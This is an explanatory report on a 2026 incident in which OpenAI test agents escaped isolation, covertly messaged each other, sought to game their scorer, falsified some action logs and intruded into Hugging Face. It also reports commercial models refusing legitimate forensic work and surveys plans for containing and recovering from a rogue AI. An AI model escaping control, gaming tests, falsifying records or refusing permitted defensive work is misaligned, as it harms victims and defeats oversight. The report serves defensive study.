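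The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. For the test, it had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment it meant to keep isolated. The agents got out, and nobody directed what they did next. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. The agents could change their methods when defenders responded, unlike NotPetya, which also spread without anyone directing it.

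### Five days of intrusion and the start of the clean-up

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions by the agents, according to its online replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The table combines daily counts from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) with dates from the two companies' disclosures and a later OpenAI technical report.

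| July 2026 | What happened | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First recovered action, at 02:28 UTC | 3,779 |
| 10 | Agents searched for information and passwords | 1,135 |
| 11 | Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 7,677 |
| 12 | Agents spread through its internal network | 3,892 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cut network access; last recovered action, at 14:14 UTC | 1,130 |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | |
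| 20 | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible | |
| 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part | |
| 27 | Hugging Face published a detailed timeline | |

On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. They went from running commands on a single worker to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By contrast, the people who attacked Ukraine's power companies in 2015 had been inside the networks for more than six months before they opened a breaker.

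The busiest two days fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to separate real warnings from routine noise, detected the intrusion. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), it underrated the severity of the signals and did not alert the staff on call. Some of the agents' head start therefore came from the failure to alert staff, which is easy to fix. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

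Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July, three days after the last recovered action, the company had closed the route the agents used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. The company had only begun replacing other passwords and keys as a precaution. The disclosure does not mention the rebuilding of a third of the infrastructure, which the post-mortem revealed eleven days later, so three days is best read as the minimum for the whole clean-up.

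The case provides no figure for restoration time. Hugging Face apologised for any disruption but reported no general outage, and it found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

### Why a third of the infrastructure had to go

As they worked, the agents left code from hacking exercises across Hugging Face's machines. To the responders, it looked very much like evidence of rootkits, which are malware that gives an intruder lasting control of a computer while hiding itself. Practice attacks presumably contain much of the same code as real ones. Staff rebuilt any system they had doubts about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reproduces a news report on the post-mortem.

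The logs were confusing too, with thousands of lines of incoherent text alongside the agents' commentary on their own work. The agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, and followed sophisticated attacks with pointless or malformed commands. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues in an article for SANS, a security-training company, that rebuilding from trusted copies "beats reconstructing a possibly hallucinated attack path".

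The agents appear to have confused the responders by accident. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in the Plum Island exercise, where researchers lost a day to an ordinary quirk of the grid that they mistook for an attack. An attacker that planted false traces on purpose could presumably waste more of the responders' time.

How much time depends on what it costs to rebuild a machine. Suppose that inspecting a suspicious machine takes *I* hours, rebuilding it takes *R* hours, and a share *p* of the suspicious machines really are infected. If staff inspect every machine and rebuild only the infected ones, they spend an average of

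*I* + *pR* hours per machine,

compared with *R* hours if they rebuild them all. Inspection saves time only when *I* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*.

In a hypothetical case where a cloud server takes four hours to inspect and one to rebuild, staff should rebuild every suspicious server without inspecting it, and false traces would then hardly slow them down. A computer that controls a substation might need 40 hours to rebuild and test. If inspection takes 10 hours and one machine in ten is infected, inspecting every machine and rebuilding only the infected ones takes 14 hours per machine on average. False traces that triple the inspection time raise this to 34 hours, only six hours less than rebuilding every machine. This calculation ignores infections that inspectors miss, which would strengthen the case for rebuilding.

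Hugging Face was close to the first of these examples. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure", where staff replace a server from a standard copy and never modify it in place, among the methods that worked. A company that already works this way has done much of the preparation for a clean rebuild.

Hugging Face also had copies of its software that it could trust. The agents gained the ability to change the company's source code, which could have let them spread malicious code through its software, as attackers did with M.E.Doc. They opened a draft change, but nobody merged it, and the company's published software still matched the expected hashes.

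Stolen passwords and keys were harder to deal with than machines. The agents had encoded much of what they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. Replacing only those would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face decoded the rest and also replaced the credentials for groups of machines that the agents had not directly accessed. This wider replacement would have disabled many of the credentials the search had missed, even if the decoding had failed.

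### The models that refused to help

A person would need about 1,470 hours, or 37 working weeks, to read all 17,613 actions at five minutes each. Hugging Face used AI for this work and says it did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face's responders first sent the attack data to commercial models, which run on their providers' computers, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests. Analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands and asking what they do, and the rules could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work.

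The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It helped them decode the agents' files, list the exposed passwords and reconstruct the order of events. Because they ran the model themselves, the attack data, which contained working passwords, never left the company.

The attacking agents worked with reduced safeguards, while the tool the defenders chose first had its full safeguards. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety rules on commercial models, and it shared its experience with the providers, who could in principle give known responders wider access. Lee doubts that responders could rely on such exceptions during an emergency and says their fallback should be a tested model.

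Few organisations could have switched as easily. Hugging Face hosts AI models, and it had the computers to run a large one and staff who knew how. A water company would probably have neither, and a power company in a blackout would also have to find electricity for the machines. Both could prepare by choosing a model, testing it on old attack data and keeping it on hardware disconnected from their main network. This is the same kind of preparation as keeping a clean laptop and recent grid data ready to help operators restart a grid.

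AI did not remove the need for people either. After the incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts their AI usage, which OpenAI provided free, at roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators were studying how the agents had behaved, and a responder who has to decide whether a control computer is safe to reconnect needs a more dependable answer than they did.

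### Seven hundred agents studying a test

METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that a fault in the test made impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the answers, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. METR's explanation is probably better, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from the results of their actions.

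Under either reading, the agents had no reason to prevent a recovery. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a cloud command that could have destroyed something, it asked for a simulation instead of running the command. The only customer content it reached was five datasets connected with the test, according to the extracts in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), or parts of three, according to the post-mortem.

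The clean-up is a poor measure of recovery from a hostile AI, mainly because OpenAI's agents destroyed almost nothing, even though they had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems for more than a day. NotPetya's makers, by contrast, wanted to destroy data, and Maersk needed weeks or months to recover.

The number of agents supports the claim that past recoveries understate the problem. Human attackers are limited by how many skilled people they can find, and few groups could put 700 people on one target over a weekend. The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. An agent that found a working password could post it for all the others.

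The repeated steps in Hugging Face's logs suggest that agents often did not know what others had already done. They also left behind encryption keys that made the decoding easier. The post-mortem recommends planting false passwords and decoy systems, because current agents are bad at telling them from real ones. Decoy fuel plants similarly drew many of the bombs aimed at Leuna. But decoys that fool the agents of 2026 may not fool later ones, so defenders would have to keep improving them.

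METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached the answer. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. A responder investigating an intrusion would read the same records. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with its own, which is a good reason to keep logs where an intruder cannot change them.

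### A return within two days of the repair

OpenAI had repaired an earlier compromise of its test environment on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on the 7th, but agents began escaping again on the 8th, about two days after the repair. They used a different weakness, so the repair had closed the route it was meant to close.

The responders did not fully understand what they were repairing. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the tests could continue. When the incident response leaders dealt with the compromise in July, they did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. Like agencies after the SolarWinds compromise, OpenAI had to choose whether to act before it had investigated fully. It did so, and fixed the weakness without dealing with the behaviour that had led the agents to find it.

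The agents may have learned some of that behaviour in training. Those that set up the new means of communication on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board was in use. Closing a route does not remove what a model has learned about looking for one. A human team also remembers its last intrusion, but a developer can start thousands of copies of a trained model in an afternoon, each with everything the model learned.

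OpenAI's systems suffered another intrusion on 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its own systems. Agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need a hidden program that had survived the clean-up. A search for malware would have missed the danger, because a stolen key is a short piece of data that does nothing until someone uses it.

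The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, describes these events as three successive agent societies, each rising from the ashes of the one before. This fits how information and habits passed from one group to the next, but it makes the comebacks look more independent than they were, because OpenAI launched every new group. METR reports that the tests beginning on 8 July started tens of thousands of agents. A power company that had just shut out an intruder would not restart it two days later, so the attacker would need its own computers and a new way in to return.

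The agents did respond to partial defences during the intrusion. When a connection stopped working, they switched to another, and when a temporary workspace expired, they rebuilt their tools in the next one, according to extracts from the company's report in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Blocking one connection at a time would not have stopped them. Hugging Face instead shut down the service that the agents were exploiting and cut internal network access.

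### How much credit the defenders deserve

Hugging Face contained the intrusion about two and a half days after the agents entered its systems, and a week before anyone told it whose agents they were. That is a strong result against hundreds of agents, and the best evidence in this case that past cyberattacks, with recoveries in hours or days, might still be a reasonable guide to recovery time.

But the attack had already slowed before the defenders removed the attacker. Recorded actions fell from about 320 an hour on 11 July to 160 an hour on the 12th and 80 an hour on the 13th, counting only the time up to the last recorded action. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not say why so many stopped together. Nobody knows how long containment would have taken if all 700 agents had kept going.

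The defenders also had an advantage that most victims would lack, which was that OpenAI could switch the agents off. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the test and began rebuilding its own compromised systems. It reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Although OpenAI owned the computers, it took ten days from the 19 July alert that began its response to find the last running version. Hugging Face could not have taken any of these steps, and if an AI were running on stolen or rented machines in several countries, no single owner could take them either.

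The weaknesses were ordinary. Hugging Face said a capable human attacker could have found the same ones, and most of the agents' attempts failed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find a way in if there is one. If he is right, luck and obscurity will protect companies less than they used to, but the remedy is still to fix known kinds of mistake. Defenders can use the same models to look for these mistakes, as OpenAI did after the incident when it had its own models search its critical systems for weaknesses.

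Both companies worked under good conditions. They had electricity, telephones, specialist staff and outside security firms, none of which were under attack. The other companies whose services the agents had used could also cooperate. If the same agents had entered a few hundred companies that weekend, many would have sought help from the same security firms at the same time.

### From cloud servers to control equipment

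None of the machines that Hugging Face rebuilt operated breakers or pumps. The agents had trained and practised for breaking into cloud software, where they could fail thousands of times because a failed attempt usually had no consequences for them. Mistakes are riskier on a grid's control network, where an unexpected command may trip equipment and bring an engineer to the site. Equipment also varies between utilities, so agents that practised on simulations would need to know what a particular utility had installed.

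Recovery would also differ because a company can replace a suspect cloud server remotely, whereas many of a utility's control devices are in substations that crews would have to visit. Suppose a utility has 900 such devices and, like Hugging Face, decides to rebuild a third of them because it cannot rule out hidden malware. If nine crews each need five hours per device, including travel and tests, the work takes 34 rounds, or 170 hours. That is just over seven days of round-the-clock work, and the agents could cause it without damaging anything. Customers could have power during that week if staff operated the substations by hand, but a crew operating one substation could not rebuild the controls at another.

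## Plans for recovering from a loss of control over AI

After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI could switch off its own agents. But if an AI were running on computers its developer did not control, governments might have to shut down what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or even the power supply. They would then have to decide when to turn everything back on. Most published plans for a loss of control focus on detecting and stopping the AI. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 plan is one of the few that also consider how society would recover.

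### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

In Gruetzemacher's plan, defenders first contain the AI by cutting off enough of what it needs that it can no longer act freely. They then neutralise the threat by removing the AI or making sure it cannot resume. During recovery, they repair the harm done by the AI and by the containment itself. Some repairs can begin during containment, but the services they cut off should stay off until they have neutralised the threat.

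An AI operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of increasing harm to people from a shutdown, with electricity last. An AI might survive in one region with only some of them.

The plan treats adversarial and accidental incidents differently. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems interact. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could intervene.

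For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading during a crash. Against an adversary, officials would instead authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Past restoration times are probably a better guide to recovery from accidents than from attacks by an adaptive AI. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, protective devices disconnected equipment before it broke, and operators restored nearly all demand within a day. AI systems shut down by a similar safeguard might be restarted about as quickly.

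But some accidents would be slow to undo. Gruetzemacher includes cases where people rely on AI for so many years that they forget how to manage without it. In 2015, the Ukrainian companies' engineers could still run substations by hand. A utility whose engineers had lost that skill might recover slowly even if the AI did nothing to stop it.

### Three classes of severity

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes according to how much infrastructure defenders would have to shut down.

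| Class | What defenders shut down | Expected harm from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most one data centre | little beyond that site |
| 1 | groups of data centres, parts of networks, robots | severe economic damage, possible breakdown of supply chains |
| 2 | power and production over wide areas | disrupted medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

A Class 0 incident could still require a long clean-up. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that spreads malware through previously unknown software flaws before its developer shuts it down. Even after the shutdown, the victims might face the sort of rebuilding that took Maersk weeks or months.

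Under this plan, a shutdown is justified when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the shutdown would do. Shutting down at that point would about double the total harm. It would not double the repair work, because most of the harm from a shutdown comes from missing services rather than broken equipment. Restoration could still take much longer, because the shutdown would cut off users whom the AI had never affected.

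Class 2 measures would also need very strong evidence and approval from the highest level of government. Gruetzemacher doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly. Damage could therefore accumulate for some time before containment began.

### Why restoring services early could undo the containment

If defenders restore networks or power while the AI can still return, they may end up where they were before containment. Gruetzemacher writes that this "resets the clock". The AI could have left dormant copies on many devices that would restart once services came back, and a copy with a record of the failed attempt might do better next time. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI, whose agents began escaping again two days after it repaired its test environment.

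A quiet period would not prove that the AI had gone. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that it has survived, and that a surviving AI would reveal itself once every ten days on average. After 30 days with no sign of it, the chance that it has survived falls to about 5%. But if a surviving AI would wait for services to return before acting, responders would see no sign of it whether or not it had survived, and the chance would stay at 50%. They would have to look for copies or test a small part of the network, and an AI that recognised the test might stay quiet during it.

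According to Gruetzemacher, keeping some services off indefinitely or replacing the computing and network equipment altogether would almost certainly neutralise the threat. Few governments would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

### Services kept off on purpose

Storm records contain almost nothing comparable to checking whether an AI has compromised a system before reconnecting it. After a storm, utilities normally reconnect customers as soon as it is safe. The closest parallel is the inspection of flooded homes after Hurricane Sandy, but inspectors could see whether the wiring was damaged, and a mistake in one house would not have blacked out the city again.

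A better precedent is the SolarWinds compromise, after which CISA required the worst-affected US agencies to spend three to five days offline, though the rest of the internet kept working.

How long defenders should wait depends partly on how much work they would lose if the AI returned. Suppose they search for *S* days before each attempt to restore service, restoration takes *R* days, and there is a chance *q* that the AI returns at the end and forces them to start again. The expected time until service is back for good is

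(*S* + *R*) / (1 − *q*) days.

The table assumes that *q* is 80% with no search and halves with each week of searching.

| Days of searching | Chance that the AI returns | Expected days if restoration takes 3 | Expected days if restoration takes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15 | 150 |
| 7 | 40% | 17 | 62 |
| 14 | 20% | 21 | 55 |
| 28 | 5% | 33 | 61 |

If restoration takes three days, as it might when nothing is broken, searching first doesn't save time. Defenders can restore service at once and try again if the AI comes back. If restoration takes 30 days, searching for two weeks first cuts the expected total from 150 days to 55, which is still nearly twice as long as the same restoration would take after a storm.

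These numbers are invented and cover only time. A longer search could avoid new damage from another return, but each extra day without water or medicine could kill people.

Waiting also makes the restart harder, because a long deliberate blackout would drain every backup battery, as the Plum Island exercise assumed. Officials planning a shutdown could avoid some of this by keeping power on at essential sites or by shutting the grid down in sections.

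Defenders may not need to keep everything off. Gruetzemacher suggests that they might restore power without ending the containment if networks and people's devices stayed disconnected. The Ukrainian companies similarly supplied customers for more than two months without remote control. The deliberate delay might then mostly affect communications, payments and other digital services. But crews would still need a way to talk to each other, and many repairs now depend on digital records and orders for parts.

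Officials might well choose a disruptive shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, in which about 50 participants in all played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Players in all four exercises wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards preventive action even if it was disruptive.

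The players included former deputy secretaries and serving officials, but each exercise lasted only two hours and nobody suffered the consequences of a shutdown, so real leaders might hesitate longer. The players also doubted that the US government could carry out a wide shutdown, because private companies run most of the systems and many robots come from abroad.

### How little the other plans cover recovery

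Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote RAND's most direct study of emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They group their recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, with no separate heading for recovery. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments that have not agreed when such an emergency begins have probably not agreed when it ends, and its end determines when services come back.

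Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Two of these scenarios involved disruption of critical infrastructure, and four ended in human extinction. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

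Stix and colleagues rank scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has set in motion. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones up again. An attack that defenders stopped in a day would therefore have low persistence, even if it left a city waiting two years for transformers. In practice they use economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, so a long recovery would still raise the score, but nobody could work out the restoration time from it. They mention emergency response plans as one way to limit the danger and leave the details to others.

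The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* in February 2026. Gruetzemacher summarises it as a study of gaps in how the government handles the risk. In separate work, Jess Whittlestone and H. Hobbs of the same think tank set out conditions for losing control: an AI's goals differ from what people intended, it resists correction, and it has enough power to matter. Both works address causes and oversight, which are questions that arise well before anyone has to restore infrastructure.

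Other plans have a similar emphasis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels, and at the highest level, corrective measures no longer work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examines how well the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes adding AI to China's existing emergency management system. That could help with recovery if the agencies that restore services after natural disasters were involved from the start.

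This work contains almost no estimates of recovery time. Gruetzemacher, who discusses recovery more than most, gives none, and neither do Smith and colleagues. Nobody has recovered from a loss of control on this scale, so a precise estimate would be mostly guesswork. But a planner could at least estimate how long a city could go without networks, or how long operators would need to restart a grid they had deliberately shut down. The plans lend some support to the claim that storm records leave out an important delay, but they don't show how long that delay would be.

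### Whether an AI would destroy what it needs

An AI that blacked out a country might cut off its own power, and it would eventually need replacement parts. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI trying to survive would cause as much destruction as it could, at least while it still relied on people to maintain its hardware.

However, an AI might need only a small fraction of the electricity that a country needs. A data centre drawing 100 MW would use less than 1% of the 18 GW that Ukraine needed on a cold day in January 2026. An AI could try to spare the lines and plants that supplied it, or run in a country that the attack had not touched. Defenders would still have some advantage, because a data centre running at full power during a blackout is easy to notice and people can disconnect it by hand.

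Dependence on infrastructure also restrains an AI only if the AI takes it into account. NotPetya hit Russian state companies even though Russia was probably behind it. Stix and colleagues distinguish misaligned goals from malfunctions, and a malfunctioning AI could damage the grid it runs on without planning for what comes next. An AI working for a state might not be deterred by losing its computers in the target country if others were running safely at home.

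This dependence also creates a problem for defenders, because everyone else relies on the same electricity and networks as the AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three extreme ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. Buildings would partly shield the computers inside them from the pulses, while long power lines would pick up much more of the energy, so defenders could wreck the grid and leave many data centres intact.

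In the backlog model, the defenders' own pulses would raise the number of damaged sites *B*. If the pulses destroyed large power transformers, recovery could take years. Vermeer also warns that an AI might restore itself from backed-up systems afterwards, when people had lost the computers and telephones they needed to respond. An internet shutdown would break less equipment, but it would disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, and that preventing a loss of control matters most.

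### After a failed attempt

An AI might also use up its best opportunities in one attack. Defenders would fix the flaws it had used, cancel stolen passwords and watch for similar attacks. If the AI had also lost its computers, it might have no practical way to attack again. New damage *a* would then be zero, as it was in Ukraine after the first evening in 2015, and ordinary restoration times would be a fair guide to how long repairs would take.

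The usual answer to this argument is that some copies of the AI would survive. If an AI had left copies on a million devices and defenders cleaned 99.9% of them, a thousand copies would remain. But a stored copy does nothing until it has a computer powerful enough to run it. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI might spread the computation across many ordinary devices, but acknowledges that it would then run very slowly.

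Defenders could therefore concentrate on the places where a copy of the AI could run quickly. They could feasibly check large data centres before reconnecting them, but not every phone and laptop in a country. Gruetzemacher proposes a "safe mode" in which data centres would restart with limited functions until someone had verified them. This would not remove every copy, but it could keep the remaining copies too slow to do much harm while power and telephone service came back.

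Even if the AI were gone, defenders would still face delays because they might not know it. After a failed attack, repairs could therefore be as quick as after a storm, but reconnection could take much longer.

### AI on the defenders' side

Responders in past recoveries did not have today's AI, which can trace faults, find compatible parts, plan routes for crews and read logs, as it did at Hugging Face. In all four of Smith and colleagues' exercises, some players argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defence, and they wanted plans for continuing to develop that defence during an attack.

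How much AI helps depends on how much of the recovery time goes to work like diagnosis. Suppose responders need 20 days to find out what is wrong and 40 days to repair it. If AI cuts the diagnosis to two days, the whole recovery takes 42 days instead of 60, or 30% less. If the repair instead takes 900 days because a transformer has to be built, the same help shortens the recovery by only 2%. AI might also speed up manufacturing or find a usable spare, but the transformer still could not be moved over a bridge too weak to carry it.

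If officials shut down data centres and networks to contain one AI, they also lose most of the others, which could include those that responders use. Responders would then need a model on their own hardware, as Hugging Face had. They would also have to be confident that the attacker had not altered the model, and might reasonably be wary of one closely related to the AI they were fighting.

Some proposed tools would act more independently. Vermeer considers an AI that hunts and removes the rogue AI, and programs that spread through computers to compete with it for resources. Gruetzemacher thinks these would suit neutralisation better than containment, because they would not immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on. A hunting AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, so its makers could lose control of it too. Using AI to sort logs and schedule repairs is much less risky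 and could still save weeks.

### Physical limits on both sides

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so it could not pass a physical barrier by thinking harder. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, argues that safeguards which stop an AI when it tries to do harm would also help against a state or company misusing an obedient AI.

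An AI that could copy itself quickly would still need factories and vehicles to repeat physical strikes, just as Russia did in Ukraine.

But destruction usually takes much less physical work than repair. An attacker might damage a transformer in minutes, while a replacement takes years to arrive. If an attacker could do serious damage through software alone, limits on transport and manufacture would mainly slow the defenders.

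Even without robots, an AI could pay, deceive or persuade people to do some physical tasks for it, and some of them might not know they were working for an AI. But these accomplices could refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Gruetzemacher draws on Vermeer and Heitzenrater to argue that security engineers should close off the reliable routes of attack and leave an AI with only uncertain ones, such as persuasion. That would make a long campaign harder than a single attack, because each new strike would bring another risk of discovery.

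### What preparedness measures could shorten

The players in RAND's exercises and Gruetzemacher propose measures that would help with different parts of the claim.

| Measure | Proposed by | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for shutting down only selected systems | players in Smith and colleagues' exercises | services kept off on purpose |
| Fast analysis of attacks and AI models | players in Smith and colleagues' exercises | services kept off on purpose, re-attack |
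| Trusted emergency communications | players in Smith and colleagues' exercises | strikes on many sectors, disrupted repair logistics |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | players in Smith and colleagues' exercises | strikes on many sectors, corrupted software |
| More robust supplies of food, medicine and power | Gruetzemacher | strikes on many sectors, services kept off on purpose |
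| Safe mode for restarting data centres | Gruetzemacher | corrupted software, re-attack |
| Physical shutdown controls for energy plants, with two people needed to restart them | Gruetzemacher | re-attack |

Targeted shutdown plans may be the most worthwhile to prepare, because they reduce the number of people who lose service. Officials writing them would need to know which systems are vulnerable, who operates them and what else would stop working if those systems were shut down. The players in the exercises wanted this information but did not have it. Most of it could be collected in advance, and it would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack.

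Supplies of food and medicine would give defenders more time to search before restoring services, though they would not bring electricity back any sooner. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will also be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can survive it. More speculatively, an AI might be deterred if it expected a shutdown that people could withstand, but Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

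Some safeguards would slow an ordinary recovery. If two authorised people have to be present to restart each power station, a flooded road or a sick colleague can delay the restart. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers themselves fail, so a faulty breaker could cut off a service when there was no attack. Utilities could limit both problems by training enough staff and testing the equipment regularly, but they would have to pay for this every year.

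The measures in the table do little for repair crews or spare equipment, which were central to recovery at Leuna and in Ukraine. The most detailed proposals on spares, such as the National Academies' plan for universal transformers, come from work on the power grid. Officials preparing for a loss of control could adopt those proposals without developing anything specific to AI.

Spending on recovery preparations is easier to justify if they also help in less extreme cases. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become routine as companies connect AI agents to already complicated systems. A country that recovers from them cheaply could gain more from AI in the long run than one that adopted it first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the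 United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AI develops. Frequent small incidents would also give repair crews practice and planners data on recovery times, though mostly for accidents rather than attacks by an AI trying to prevent repairs.
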